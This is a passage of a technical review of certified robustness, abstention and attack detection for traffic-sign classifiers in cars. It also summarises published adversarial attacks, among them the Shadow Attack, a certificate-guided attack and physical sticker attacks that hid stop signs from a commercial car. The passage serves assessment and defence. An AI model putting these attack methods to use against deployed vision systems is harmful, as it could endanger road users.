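Let ε be 1 and the untouched input −0.1. At radius 2, the range runs from −2.1 to 1.9, and the certifier uses the line 0. The smallest lead it can prove is 0.5 − 0.2 × 1.9 = 0.12. This is positive, so it issues a certificate. An attacker then moves the input to 0.1, using a fifth of the budget. At radius 1, the range runs from −0.9 to 1.1, and the certifier uses the line t. The smallest lead it can prove is 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.9 = −0.22, so it finds no certificate and the system abstains, even though the untouched input had a certificate at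 2ε.

Trying both lines would fix this example. Lipschitz certifiers meet the condition even though they are incomplete too, so incompleteness alone is not the cause. Interval bound propagation, which tracks only the lowest and highest value of each neuron, also meets the condition for ℓ∞ budgets, because its bounds for a small box always lie within its bounds for a larger box around it. A developer has to check that the car's certifier meets this condition before treating the share of signs certified at 2ε as a minimum coverage under attack.

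### A count of 10,000 signs

In this invented example, a classifier labels 9,500 of 10,000 untouched signs correctly. At radius ε, 7,000 signs have a certificate, 100 of them for a wrong label. At 2ε, 5,000 have a certificate, 50 of them for a wrong label. The certifier meets the condition above. The first row shows results on the untouched signs, and the other rows show the worst results that the two proofs allow when an attacker can alter every sign by up to ε.

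| | Accepted, right | Accepted, wrong | Abstained | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6,900 | 100 | 3,000 | 1.4% |
| Attack to raise selective error | 4,950 | 500 | 4,550 | 9.2% |
| Attack to force abstention | 4,950 | 50 | 5,000 | 1.0% |
| Attack on the same classifier without abstention | 6,900 | 3,100 | 0 | 31% |

In the second row, wrong answers can come only from the 500 signs that the classifier misreads even when they are unaltered. Without an attack, the car abstains on 400 of these, but an attacker may be able to alter each one so that its wrong label is certified, as with the faded 30 mph sign. This is possible only where the wrongly labelled region is wide enough to hold a ball of radius ε that contains the unaltered crop, so the true number of accepted errors could be well below 500.

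The attacker may also be able to make the car abstain on all 1,950 signs that the classifier reads correctly with a radius of at least ε but less than 2ε. Only the 4,950 correctly read signs with a certificate at 2ε are sure to remain. If the attacker removes all the others, 500 of the 5,450 accepted answers are wrong, or 9.2%.

The clean figure of 1.4% doesn't carry over to an attack. Selective error is a share of the accepted signs, and although the proof fixes the label of each accepted sign, an attacker can still influence which signs the car accepts. If the attacker alters only 100 signs, all chosen from the 400 misread ones on which the car would abstain, there could be 200 wrong answers among 7,100 accepted signs. Selective error would double to 2.8%, although 99% of the signs were untouched.

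Selective error can also fall during an attack, so an engineer who monitored only that measure could see an improvement. In the third row it is 1.0%, lower than with no attack, while half of all signs go to the fallback.

A claim is safer if it is based on wrong answers as a share of all signs. No matter how the attacker uses the budget, the car accepts at most 500 wrong labels in 10,000, which is the number the classifier would produce with no attacker and no abstention. Without abstention, up to 3,100 labels could be wrong under attack, because the certificates would guarantee only 6,900 right answers (last row of the table).

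The smoothing results that Zargarbashi and colleagues report for ImageNet allow a similar count with real images. At a radius of 0.25, 64.91% of the untouched images had a certificate, and 53.61% had one for the right label. The clean selective error, the share of certified images whose certificate was for the wrong label, was therefore 17%. At a radius of 0.50, 47.62% had a certificate for the right label.

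With a budget of 0.25, an attacked image can be accepted only if the untouched image had a winning vote for the same label. In Zargarbashi and colleagues' figures for radius zero, 78.79% of the images had a clear winning vote and 60.00% had one for the right label. Ignoring sampling error, at most about 18.8% of the images can therefore get an accepted wrong answer. At least 47.62% are accepted and right, so selective error under attack could reach 28%.

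### Does a certificate show that nobody altered the sign?

An accepted crop may still have been manipulated. In their position paper, Cullen and colleagues present a theorem that an input's certificate gives no information about whether someone has attacked it. Lorenz and colleagues take the opposite view, writing that run-time certification "can guarantee that the input was not manipulated by an attacker".

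The proof of the acceptance rule supports Cullen and colleagues, since it covers crops that an attacker has altered. For example, if an attacker changes one colour value in a crop with a radius of 0.30 by a single brightness step, a distance of about 0.004, any certifier that meets the shrinkage condition will still give a radius of at least 0.296. The car accepts the altered crop with a certificate, and the alteration does no harm.

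Lorenz and colleagues word their abstract more carefully, saying that a certain class of attacks "could not have changed the outcome". The proof establishes exactly this for changes of up to ε. Their experiments concern attacks that make a system abstain, so their results do not depend on the stronger sentence.

The certified radius is a safe distance from the nearest image with a different label. Cullen and colleagues note that researchers often describe it as a safe distance from the nearest adversarial example, which is equivalent only when the current label is right. The car cannot check this. If an attacker has already changed "stop" to "give way", the nearest image with a different label may be one the classifier correctly reads as "stop".

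They do not dispute the acceptance rule, because they accept that the label stays constant if the attacker keeps to the certified distance and norm. For anyone who accepts that the attacker will keep to those limits, a certificate is good reason to believe that an attack did not change the label. Their argument that only the absence of a certificate is reliable enough to act on therefore goes too far.

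A missing certificate is poor evidence of an attack. In the count above, 3,000 of 10,000 untouched signs had no certificate. If an attacker altered 10 signs in 10,000 and the car abstained on all of them, only about one abstention in 300 would be due to the attack.

### Certified adversarial examples

An attacker who exceeds the budget can produce an input that receives both a wrong label and a certificate. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) built such inputs in *Breaking certified defenses* with a method called the Shadow Attack. Instead of limiting the length of the change, as most attacks do, it penalises features that a viewer might notice: sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, large shifts in overall colour, and changes that differ between the red, green and blue values. Against smoothing, the attack searches for a change that makes the base classifier give the same wrong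 label to as many noisy copies as possible.

The attack succeeded on every tested image on which the smoothed classifier did not abstain. For CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the average certified radius was 0.47 for natural images and 0.65 for attacked ones. For ImageNet at the same noise level, it was 0.61 for natural images and 0.38 for attacked ones, but the researchers tried only ten wrong classes there to save computing time.

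They also attacked CIFAR-10 networks whose certifier, CROWN-IBP, covers ℓ∞ changes of up to 8 brightness steps. On average across nine small networks, 33% of the attacked images received a certificate for a wrong label, more than the 28% of natural images that received one for the right label.

The CIFAR-10 results show that a small radius is an unreliable warning sign of an attack, because an attacker who aims for a large radius can get one. Cullen and colleagues suggest in the position paper that attacked inputs may tend to have smaller radii, since adversarial examples usually lie close to a boundary between labels, but they call this a heuristic with no theory behind it.

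None of these examples contradicts a certificate, as Ghiasi and colleagues say. Two certified balls with different labels cannot overlap, because an image in both would have two labels. So if x and x′ have different labels, the distance between them is greater than R(x) + R(x′). (Tramèr uses the same geometry to show that detecting attacks is nearly as hard as classifying the attacked images correctly.) Given the average CIFAR-10 radii above, the changes must have averaged more than about 0.47 + 0.65 = 1.12 in length, roughly eight times the budget of 0.141. Yet a change of that length, spread evenly over 3,072 values, is only about 5 of 255 brightness steps per value.

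To make the car accept a new label, an attacker has to perturb the traffic-sign crop by more than the clean crop's certified radius plus ε. If a correctly classified sign has a radius of 0.30, no perturbation of up to 0.441, about three times the budget, can make the car accept a wrong label.

Certificates can also help an attacker find small changes that alter an image's label. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023) devised a two-stage attack in *Et Tu Certifications*. In the first stage, the attacker moves the image towards a boundary between labels. The certificate at each point gives a distance within which the label cannot change, so the attacker saves steps by jumping just beyond it. In the second stage, once the label has changed, the attacker moves back towards the original image. The certificate at each wrongly labelled point shows how far back the attacker can go without losing the wrong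 label.

On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the attack succeeded on 91% of the images. Its median change had a length of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for projected gradient descent, a standard attack that follows the slope of the network's scores. The new attack took about half a second per image and the standard one about two seconds. On ImageNet, the new attack had a lower median than the standard one (1.14 compared with 2.05), but it also succeeded less often (63% compared with 82%), so the medians are for different sets of images.

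The attack counts an adversarial example as "confident" if its certified radius is greater than zero. The acceptance rule requires a radius of at least ε, which is harder to achieve. On CIFAR-10, the attack's changes were typically 56% longer than the clean image's certified radius. Certified balls with different labels cannot overlap, so the attacked image's own radius is then less than 56% of the clean one. It is probably much smaller in most cases, because the second stage of the attack keeps moving the image back towards the boundary. To pass the acceptance rule, an attacker would have to stop earlier and make a longer change.

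Cullen, Liu and their co-authors conclude that developers should keep certificates confidential. Developers should also withhold the vote shares, because anyone who knows them and σ can calculate the radius. This is sensible against attackers with limited access, but it doesn't change the acceptance rule's guarantee within the budget, because the proof covers an attacker who knows every certificate. Confidentiality could still make it harder to find attacks that work beyond the budget, or changes that force the car to abstain.

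### The charge of "security theater"

The position paper argues more broadly that today's certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". Words such as "guarantee" and "certified defence" suggest complete protection to the people who rely on certificates, and a company that believes its model is certifiably robust may see no need for other safeguards.

The choice of distance measure could easily mislead a non-specialist. Cullen and colleagues prove that a certificate for one measure can fail to rule out attacks that are very small in another. For example, the ℓ2 budget of 0.141 does not cover a change of one brightness step in every value of the crop, though no viewer would notice that change.

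The paper considers two replies. The first is that partial protection still makes a model more secure. Cullen and colleagues agree, but they expect overconfidence to draw attention away from other defences and from improving the model further. The second is that certification is still a tool for specialists, so its developers are not responsible for what outsiders expect of it. Cullen and colleagues answer that specialists need clear limits too, and that the systems will spread to people who do not know the details.

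Mangal and colleagues defend certification more strongly, regarding resistance to small ℓp changes as a minimum requirement for using a model where security matters. They also argue that certificates can end the cycle in which each new defence falls to a stronger attack. But they acknowledge that practitioners have not widely adopted certified defences. They report that critics find the usual attacker model too weak, because real attackers need not stay within the ℓp limit, and too strong, because real attackers often cannot control every input value.

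These positions are largely compatible. A classifier that fails under a change of 0.141 is also unsafe against stronger attackers, but one that passes may still fail against them. The dispute is mainly about how people will use certificates, and there is little evidence on this. Cullen and colleagues draw an analogy with differential privacy, a method for limiting what published statistics reveal about individuals, where a formal guarantee can end up being used as advertising. They call for research on how people understand certificates but present none of their own.

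Careful wording in an assurance case can prevent some of the misunderstanding. The developers might claim, "If the car accepts a label, the classifier would have given the same label to the unaltered crop, as long as any alteration had an ℓ2 length of at most 0.141." They would need separate evidence that the classifier's labels are correct and that attackers on the road will stay within that limit.

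## Training a model to abstain, and proving a confidence threshold in advance

A car that certifies each crop has to finish the calculation before the next frame arrives. Developers can avoid this deadline by doing the proofs before deployment. They can give the network an extra output that means "no answer", train it to use that output for altered pictures, and prove on a test set how often this works. More ambitiously, they can prove that no picture classified above a certain confidence changes its label within the perturbation budget. Either way, the car runs the network only once per crop.

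### Learning where to abstain

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, separate two kinds of error. Clean error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong or abstains on. Adversarial error is the share that an attacker can turn into accepted wrong answers. Their starting point is a classifier that abstains on every input within a distance γ of a boundary between labels. Give each input a signed margin, which is its distance to the nearest boundary, with a minus sign if its label is wrong. Then

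clean error = share of inputs with a signed margin below γ,

adversarial error ≤ share of inputs with a signed margin below ε − γ.

Setting γ = ε gives the run-time acceptance rule, and the bound then equals the plain error rate, which was 500 of the 10,000 signs counted earlier. Doubling γ to 2ε lowers the bound to 100, the number of misread signs that had a certificate at ε. It also reduces the number of unaltered signs the car gives an answer for from 7,000 to 5,000.

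Computing the exact distance takes too much computation for a deep network, so Laidlaw and Feizi estimated it by attacking each incoming image and abstaining if the attack succeeded. However, a failed attack does not prove that no other attack would succeed, and running one on every image is slow. They therefore trained a network with an additional "abstain" class, which made fewer errors of both kinds on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They tested it with six attacks but did not certify it.

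*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves that if the boundaries between labels stay fixed, a larger abstention region always lowers adversarial error and raises clean error. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since an abstention counts as an error on a clean input and a success on an altered one. The theorem does not limit what training can achieve, because training also moves the boundaries.

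### A certified abstain class

Sheikholeslami, Rezaabad and Kolter published a certified version in 2021, which Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, describe and extend. Write z_k(x′) for the network's score for label k on an altered image x′, y for the right label and a for the abstain class. The developers count an image x as verified if, for every wrong label k,

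max(z_y(x′), z_a(x′)) ≥ z_k(x′) for every x′ within ε of x.

An altered stop sign may therefore produce "stop" or no answer, but never "give way". Proving that the network always answers "stop" would be harder, because the score for "stop" would always have to be the highest, whereas here the abstain score may be highest instead. The proof uses interval bounds on each neuron. Training rewards whichever of the two acceptable outputs has the better score on the altered image, and a separate term rewards correct answers on clean images.

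Checking the condition requires the true label, which is available for a test set but not on the road. Verified error, the share of test images for which the proof fails, is therefore computed offline, and the individual answers the model gives in the car come with no certificate.

Baharlouei and colleagues added several abstain classes because altered images can lie on different sides of the clean ones. In their one-dimensional example, clean data cluster around 0 and altered data around −10 and 10. A network with no hidden layer and one abstain class can draw only one dividing line and gets about 34% of the inputs wrong. With two abstain classes, it can draw a line on each side, and the error falls below 10%. In practice, several of the classes often covered the same images. On a small CIFAR-10 network, ten abstain classes did worse than one until the researchers added a penalty for unused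 classes.

Their results for deeper networks on CIFAR-10 use ℓ∞ budgets of 8 and 16 brightness steps out of 255. Interval bounds produced the verified errors in the first three rows. The last row shows the results of β-CROWN, a slower and tighter verifier, on the networks from the third row.

| Network | Clean accuracy (8/255) | Verified error (8/255) | Clean accuracy (16/255) | Verified error (16/255) |
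|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstain class | 49.49% | 68.44% | 31.03% | 78.12% |
| One abstain class | 44.40% | 63.63% | 33.63% | 67.92% |
| Several abstain classes | 43.28% | 61.45% | 33.75% | 64.57% |
| Several, with β-CROWN | 43.28% | 57.55% | 33.75% | 62.81% |

Baharlouei and colleagues claim an improvement of more than 5 percentage points over a single abstain class on CIFAR-10. For these deeper networks, the improvement is 2.2 and 3.4 points when both their network and the single-abstain-class network are checked with interval bounds. It exceeds 5 points only when their network is checked with β-CROWN and the single-abstain-class network with interval bounds.

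Verified error also counts an abstention on an unaltered image as a success. At 16/255, β-CROWN verified 37.19% of the images, but the network classified only 33.75% of the clean images correctly, so it must have abstained on at least 3.4% of the clean images. A network that always abstained would have a verified error of zero. The verified error therefore means little without the coverage on clean images, and it is not directly comparable with the first row, where the network cannot abstain.

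The verified error of 57.55% is also hard to reconcile with a separate attack test at 8/255. In that test, projected gradient descent succeeded on 60.29% of the images against a network with several abstain classes and a clean accuracy of 43.56%. No attack can succeed on an image that a sound verifier has cleared, so the success rate cannot exceed the verified error on the same network. The two tests must have used different networks or counted successes differently, and an assessor would need to know which.

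None of these networks is accurate enough to use in a car. Baharlouei and colleagues say that even the fastest training methods of this kind were limited to MNIST and CIFAR-10. Networks without an abstain class, such as LipNeXt, have since been certified on the larger images of ImageNet, but for a small ℓ2 budget that can't be compared directly with the budgets in the table.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

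Tramèr proves a limit on how much easier it can be to notice that something is wrong with a picture than to work out what it originally showed. A detector here is a classifier that can reject an image instead of labelling it. It is robust at ε on a sign x if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. Tramèr shows how to turn any such detector into a classifier that never abstains and is robust at ε/2 on the same sign.

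Given an image x′, the new classifier returns the detector's label if there is one. If the detector rejects x′, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. If it finds none, it guesses.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to x′. If the detector accepts x′, its label is right, because x′ is within ε of x. If it rejects x′, the search will still find an accepted image within ε/2 of x′, because x is one. Any other image x″ that the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector's label for it is also right. The same argument shows that a code able to detect a given number of transmission errors can correct half as many.

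The converse starts from a classifier that is robust at ε/2. The new detector rejects x′ if the classifier gives any image within ε/2 of x′ a different label, and otherwise returns the classifier's label for x′. Suppose the attacker moves x by at most ε to x′ and the detector accepts x′. The point halfway between x and x′ is within ε/2 of both. The classifier gives this point the same label as x′, because the detector accepted x′, and the correct label, because the classifier is robust at x. The label returned for x′ is therefore correct.

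Tramèr states both results for any metric, but the second proof requires a point halfway between two inputs. Such a point exists under the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances, but may not exist under a distance that counts altered pixels, because no image lies halfway between two crops that differ in a single pixel. Neither result covers stickers, because the size of a sticker, measured as a number of adjoining altered pixels, is not a metric.

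So for the usual budgets, a reject option can at most double the attack size a classifier withstands, if computing time is unlimited. The first construction keeps the detector's clean accuracy, but the second lowers it because the detector also abstains on clean signs near a boundary.

### Checking a detector's claim

Assessors can use the theorem to test claims about detectors. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors. For each, he subtracted the clean error, the false-alarm rate and the rate of missed attacks from 100%. The result was a lower limit on the robust accuracy that the detector's developers had implicitly claimed at ε. He then compared that limit with the accuracy of the best available classifier under attack at ε/2.

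In 12 of the 14 cases, the detector's implied accuracy was higher than its benchmark. One CIFAR-10 detector implied 75% at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9, while the best classifier reached 30% at 1.45. Another, for handwritten digits, implied at least 74% at a budget of 8.9, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace one digit with another. Some of the 12 cases are less suspicious than others. One detector's implied accuracy was 7%, against a benchmark of 5%.

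Most of the developers tested their detectors against fixed attacks that were not designed to evade detection. Some used attacks designed for the detector, but these were probably weak. Other researchers later broke many of these defences.

Suppose a supplier offers a traffic-sign classifier with an attack detector, and claims 3% clean error, 2% false alarms and 1% missed attacks at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (invented figures). The claim implies that someone could build a classifier that is right on 94% of signs under every attack of up to 4/255. On CIFAR-10, the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 79% at that budget. Traffic signs may be easier, so the assessor should ask for the best published result on signs. A claim in line with that result may still be false, but if 94% is well above it, the assessor should treat the claim as unproven until independent testers have attacked the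 classifier and detector together.

The check cannot refute a claim, because the classifier in the proof is impractical. It has to search every image in a region with 3,072 dimensions. Extra computation might make robust classification possible where efficient methods fail, so a very good detector could exist even if no practical classifier matched it. Researchers have constructed artificial problems on which only inefficient classifiers are robust.

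Tramèr doubts that this explains the published results. The new classifier uses the extra computation only at inference, and needs no more training data than the detector did. Data appears to be the scarcer resource. Standard robust training already reaches 100% accuracy under attack on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the difficulty is extending that robustness to new images. Other researchers have proved that, for one synthetic problem, robustness requires more data no matter how much computation is available.

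Certified results appear to fit the theorem well. Tramèr compares a classifier with 39% certified accuracy at 4/255 with the detector of Sheikholeslami and colleagues, which had 37% at 8/255. At twice those budgets, the classifier had 33% and the detector 32%. The match may be looser, though, because Tramèr's definition counts abstentions on clean images as errors. Baharlouei and colleagues report almost the same figures for that detector, 36.4% and 32.1%, under a condition that accepts those abstentions, so its score under Tramèr's definition could be lower.

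### Guarantees for every input at once

The results so far concern test images or the crop the car is currently classifying. A global guarantee covers every possible input. No useful classifier can meet the obvious version, which requires any two inputs within ε of each other to have the same label. If a stop sign changes gradually into a give-way sign, the label has to change somewhere, and two almost identical crops on either side of that point will have different labels.

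Leino and colleagues (2021), whose certifier contained the programming error described in the first section, solved this by making the network abstain on inputs near the boundary between classes. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) explains that the network abstains if its top two outputs are too close, and that the required gap depends on the network's Lipschitz constants.

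This amounts to the acceptance rule for a Lipschitz certifier. With L as defined earlier, the car accepts a classification only when the top score exceeds the second-highest by more than Lε. For L = 10 and ε = 0.141, the gap must exceed 1.41.

A confidence threshold can give the same guarantee. Networks usually convert their scores into confidences with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. If the top score leads by m, the confidence is at most 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), so a confidence above 0.804 guarantees a lead above 1.41. In this example, no change within the budget can alter the label of a crop with a confidence above 0.804.

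The threshold is very sensitive to L. If the developers could prove only that L is at most 100, the required lead would be 14.1 and the confidence threshold about 0.9999992. The guarantee would still be true, but the classifier might never be confident enough for the car to use it.

### Proving the threshold directly

Athavale and colleagues look for the threshold without a Lipschitz bound. Their 2024 definition requires that, for all inputs x and x′ within ε of each other,

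if the confidence at x exceeds κ, then x and x′ have the same label.

To check this, they join two copies of the network, one receiving x and the other x′. They then use Marabou, an existing verification program, to search for a close pair in which the network's confidence on x is above κ and the two labels differ. If Marabou shows that no such pair exists, the threshold is proved.

A car's classifier could then return a label whenever its confidence exceeds κ and abstain otherwise. This would give the same guarantee, with the same limits, as the run-time acceptance rule.

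The proof is harder than a certificate for one crop because it also has to cover random patterns that no camera would record. One vulnerable pair anywhere among the possible inputs makes the proof fail, even if the network behaves well on every real sign.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) argues that the 2024 definition is often too strict. Its weaker, symmetric version requires matching labels only if the network's confidence exceeds the threshold on both inputs. The paper gives the example of a two-label network with a single input, where one label's score leads the other's by the value of that input. At a threshold of 0.75, the network answers only for inputs above about 1.10 or below about −1.10. Two answered inputs with different labels are therefore at least about 2.2 apart, so the symmetric version holds for ε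 = 1.5. The 2024 version fails because moving the input from 1.1 to −0.4 changes the label.

They consider this failure acceptable because the confidence at −0.4 is only 0.60, so the system would abstain. But an attacker could also make the move in reverse, shifting an untouched input from −0.4, where the system abstains, to 1.1, where it accepts an answer with the opposite label. A faded 30 mph sign that the car reads correctly but without enough confidence could then become a confident "60 mph". The symmetric version protects only the signs for which the car would have accepted an answer without an attack, while the 2024 version protects the others too. A safety claim therefore has to state which version the developers proved.

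### How far the proofs reach

In 2024, Athavale and colleagues tested networks of up to 50 neurons on four tables of personal data. For a network that rates credit risks, they found counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75. For the other three networks, which predict incomes, law students' exam results and reoffending, they proved robustness at all thresholds above 0.5, in 50 seconds or less.

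The income result may be weaker than it sounds. The network has only two labels, so its confidence is never below 0.5 and the proof covers practically every input. If gradually changing a numerical attribute altered the label, the confidence would have to pass through 0.5. The proof can therefore succeed only if the network's confidence stays close to 0.5 over a band as wide as the tolerance, or if such changes never alter the label, as would be true of a network that didn't use its numerical inputs at all.

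More labels cause a different problem. Marabou cannot handle softmax exactly, so the method replaces it with an approximation and adds an allowance for the error to the proved threshold. For n labels and an error of δ in one component, the allowance is

(n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)² + 2δ.

With δ = 0.005, as in the experiments, it is 0.01 for two labels and 0.51 for ten. The approximate network's own threshold must be at least 0.5, so for ten labels the general theorem gives a threshold of at least 1.01, which is unattainable because confidence cannot exceed 1. The approximation is more accurate at high confidence (at a confidence of 0.95, its error is at most about 0.28), so a sharper calculation could give ten-label classifiers an attainable threshold.

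The 2026 program, TwoSafe, handles larger networks. It follows a pair of inputs through the network together and keeps separate bounds on the difference between them. For a pixel between 0 and 1 and a budget of 0.1, it writes the two values as

0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b and 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c,

where a, b and c each range from −1 to 1. The shared term a moves both pixels together, while b and c keep them within 0.1 of each other. Bounding the two copies independently would lose this link and give much looser results.

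Athavale and colleagues report that TwoSafe can verify networks 500 neurons wide, or with six layers of 50, and with up to 561 inputs. They put the previous limit at 15 neurons. Two of their four case studies use networks already in use, one for classifying particles at CERN and one for recognising human activity from wearable sensors. The sign classifier has 3,072 inputs, more than five times TwoSafe's reported maximum. The CIFAR-10 networks of Baharlouei and colleagues have four convolutional layers followed by a layer of 512 neurons. These programs therefore cannot yet produce a direct proof for a typical image classifier, although Lipschitz networks can already provide global guarantees for images.

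### Thresholds that no input reaches

A network whose confidence never exceeds κ satisfies either definition automatically, because the condition applies to no input. Developers who search for the lowest provable threshold may end up close to this case. In a related test of fairness, Athavale and colleagues asked whether changing only a defendant's ethnicity could alter a prediction of reoffending. They found counterexamples at confidence thresholds of 0.5 and 0.99, and after almost three hours proved that there were none at 0.999. The proof is useful in practice only if the network often makes predictions with that much confidence.

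A confidence of 0.999 means little by itself. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten leaves every label unchanged but pushes the confidences towards 1. It also multiplies L by ten, which raises the provable threshold without making the network more robust. Thresholds from different networks are therefore not comparable.

Coverage shows whether a proved threshold is useful. If only 2% of the test crops exceed 0.999, the car hands the other 98% to its fallback, even if the proof is sound. A developer who presents such a proof should report the share of unaltered test crops above the threshold and the share of those that the classifier labels wrongly. An operator might also want a threshold chosen statistically to reach a target error rate. The car can enforce both by using the higher of the two, because a proof at κ also holds at every higher threshold.

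## Stickers on traffic signs: attacks outside the certified region

The budgets in the previous sections let an attacker change every pixel of a crop by an amount too small to notice. An attacker who puts a few stickers on a sign instead changes a small part of the picture a great deal and leaves the rest unchanged. None of the certificates described so far covers such an attack.

### The stop-sign experiments of 2017

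Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, set out to fool a classifier by altering the physical sign. This is harder than altering an image file because the camera's distance and angle vary, the camera may not register faint changes, printers cannot reproduce every colour, and the attacker cannot control the background.

Their method searches for a single pattern that works on many photographs of the sign, taken from different positions and in different light, and on cropped and brightened copies. A penalty discourages colours that a printer cannot reproduce. To decide where to put the stickers, the researchers first computed a sparse pattern over the whole sign, which showed where the classifier was most sensitive. They then confined the final pattern to those areas and shaped it to look like graffiti, which most people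 ignore.

They attacked two classifiers of their own, one trained on 17 types of US sign (91% accuracy) and one on German signs, with US stop signs substituted for the German ones (95.7%). In the stationary tests they photographed the stop sign at 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away. In the drive-by tests they filmed it from a car approaching at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame. An attack succeeded if the classifier returned the attacker's chosen label, a speed limit of 45 or 80.

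| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern on a full-size poster | US | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers | US | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers imitating written graffiti | US | 66.7% | not reported |
| Black and white stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

A confidence threshold would have helped the US classifier much more than the German one. With the black and white stickers, the US classifier's confidence in the wrong label never exceeded 0.79 in the stationary tests, so a threshold of 0.8 would have made it abstain on all 15 images. The German classifier misread 13 of its 15 images, 11 of them with confidence above 0.8.

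The researchers cropped the sign out of each image by hand. When they used roughly random crops instead, the share of images given the attackers' chosen label fell to 70% for the US classifier and 60% for the German one, although 90% and 100% respectively were still misclassified. Lu and colleagues objected in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) that a car also has to find the sign before it can classify it. Eykholt and colleagues responded by extending their method to a detector.

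### Attacks on commercial cars

Most later work also tested academic networks, but Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the US. They drove each car at 5 mph towards a sign in an empty rooftop car park and checked whether the dashboard displayed it.

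All the attacks in this test were hiding attacks, which are meant to stop the car from detecting the sign. The researchers reproduced three published attacks, including the detector version of Eykholt and colleagues' method. The cars' own networks are secret, so the researchers computed each pattern on two publicly available types of detector and hoped it would also work on the cars. Two cars could display stop signs and three could display speed limits, which gave five pairs of car and sign. With three attacks and two detector types, that made 30 combinations, and they ran each one three times.

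Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was therefore 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for transfer between networks. Both successful combinations were against the stop-sign function of the same car.

With only three runs, a combination that fails every time could still have a true success rate of up to 63%, at 95% confidence. Wang and colleagues think more runs would have changed little, because the car has several chances to detect the sign during each approach.

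To find an explanation, they showed each of the four cars a sign for one second, hid it for up to 60 seconds and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position, whereas ordinary object tracking drops an object within about 3 seconds.

This memory makes hiding attacks harder, because a single clear view is enough for the car to store the sign. It makes appearing attacks easier. These trick the car into detecting a sign that does not exist, and they have to work only once. Suppose that the approach consists of m stretches, each long enough for the car to store a sign, and that an attack works in each stretch with probability x, independently of the others. Then

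probability that a hiding attack succeeds = xᵐ,

probability that an appearing attack succeeds = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

For x = 0.5 and m = 5, these are 3% and 97%.

Wang and colleagues applied a version of this formula that lets x vary with distance. The attack based on Eykholt and colleagues' method, tested on the network it was computed for, hid the stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but in only 10.0% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. The formula gives a success rate of 6.6% for the whole approach to the sign. For two attacks by another group, transferred to six other networks, it gives 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for making a false one appear.

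The independence assumption probably makes the estimates too low for hiding and too high for appearing, since the same sticker stays on the sign throughout. Memory of signs does not fully explain the results with the cars, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks and the only car that an attack defeated has it.

When stickers change the label, the outcome depends on whether the car replaces an earlier reading with a later one, a question Wang and colleagues raise but did not test. The graffiti stickers of 2017 made the classifier read "speed limit 45" in every image from 15 feet or more, but in only one of the five images from 5 feet. A car that kept its first reading would keep the wrong label, while one that updated would often have the right label at 5 feet from the stop sign, which is too late to brake.

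Two published attacks, computed without any knowledge of the one vulnerable car's network, hid a stop sign from it every time, so a low average does not help its manufacturer. In an assurance case, this result would be a rebutting defeater for any claim that stickers cannot hide stop signs from this car.

### How far a sticker lies outside the budget

Consider a colour crop of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers. It has 150,528 values between 0 and 1. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5, spread evenly, allows a change of

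0.5/√150,528 ≈ 0.0013

per value, about a third of one brightness step. Now suppose that a sticker covers 5% of the image and changes each value there by 0.5 (illustrative figures). Its ℓ2 size is

√(0.05 × 150,528 × 0.5²) ≈ 43,

about 87 times the radius. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 could make a change of this strength to only one colour value of one pixel.

Certifying a much larger radius is not realistic. Smoothing with 100,000 noisy copies can certify a radius of at most about 3.8σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. A radius of 43 would therefore require σ above 11, on a picture whose pixel values run from 0 to 1.

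A large certified radius can also cover signs with a different meaning, and no better method could solve this problem. Suppose that someone can turn the "3" of a 30 sign into an "8" by painting black strokes on 1% of the image. Changing those values from white to black has an ℓ2 size of √1,505, or about 39. A classifier with a certified radius of 43 on the 30 sign would therefore have to read the resulting "80" as "30", even if it were a genuine 80 sign. The problem is worse with the ℓ∞ distance, because a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any picture into the same uniform grey, so every picture would need the same label.

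A workable certificate for stickers therefore has to limit where the attacker can make changes, and leave their strength unlimited.

### Recovery and detection

A patch certificate assumes that the attacker can change pixels arbitrarily inside a region of limited size, anywhere in the image, but cannot change the rest. *CrossCert* (2024) distinguishes two guarantees. Under certified recovery, the system returns the right label regardless of the patch's content or location. Under certified detection, it returns either the right label or a warning, and the car can abstain when it receives a warning.

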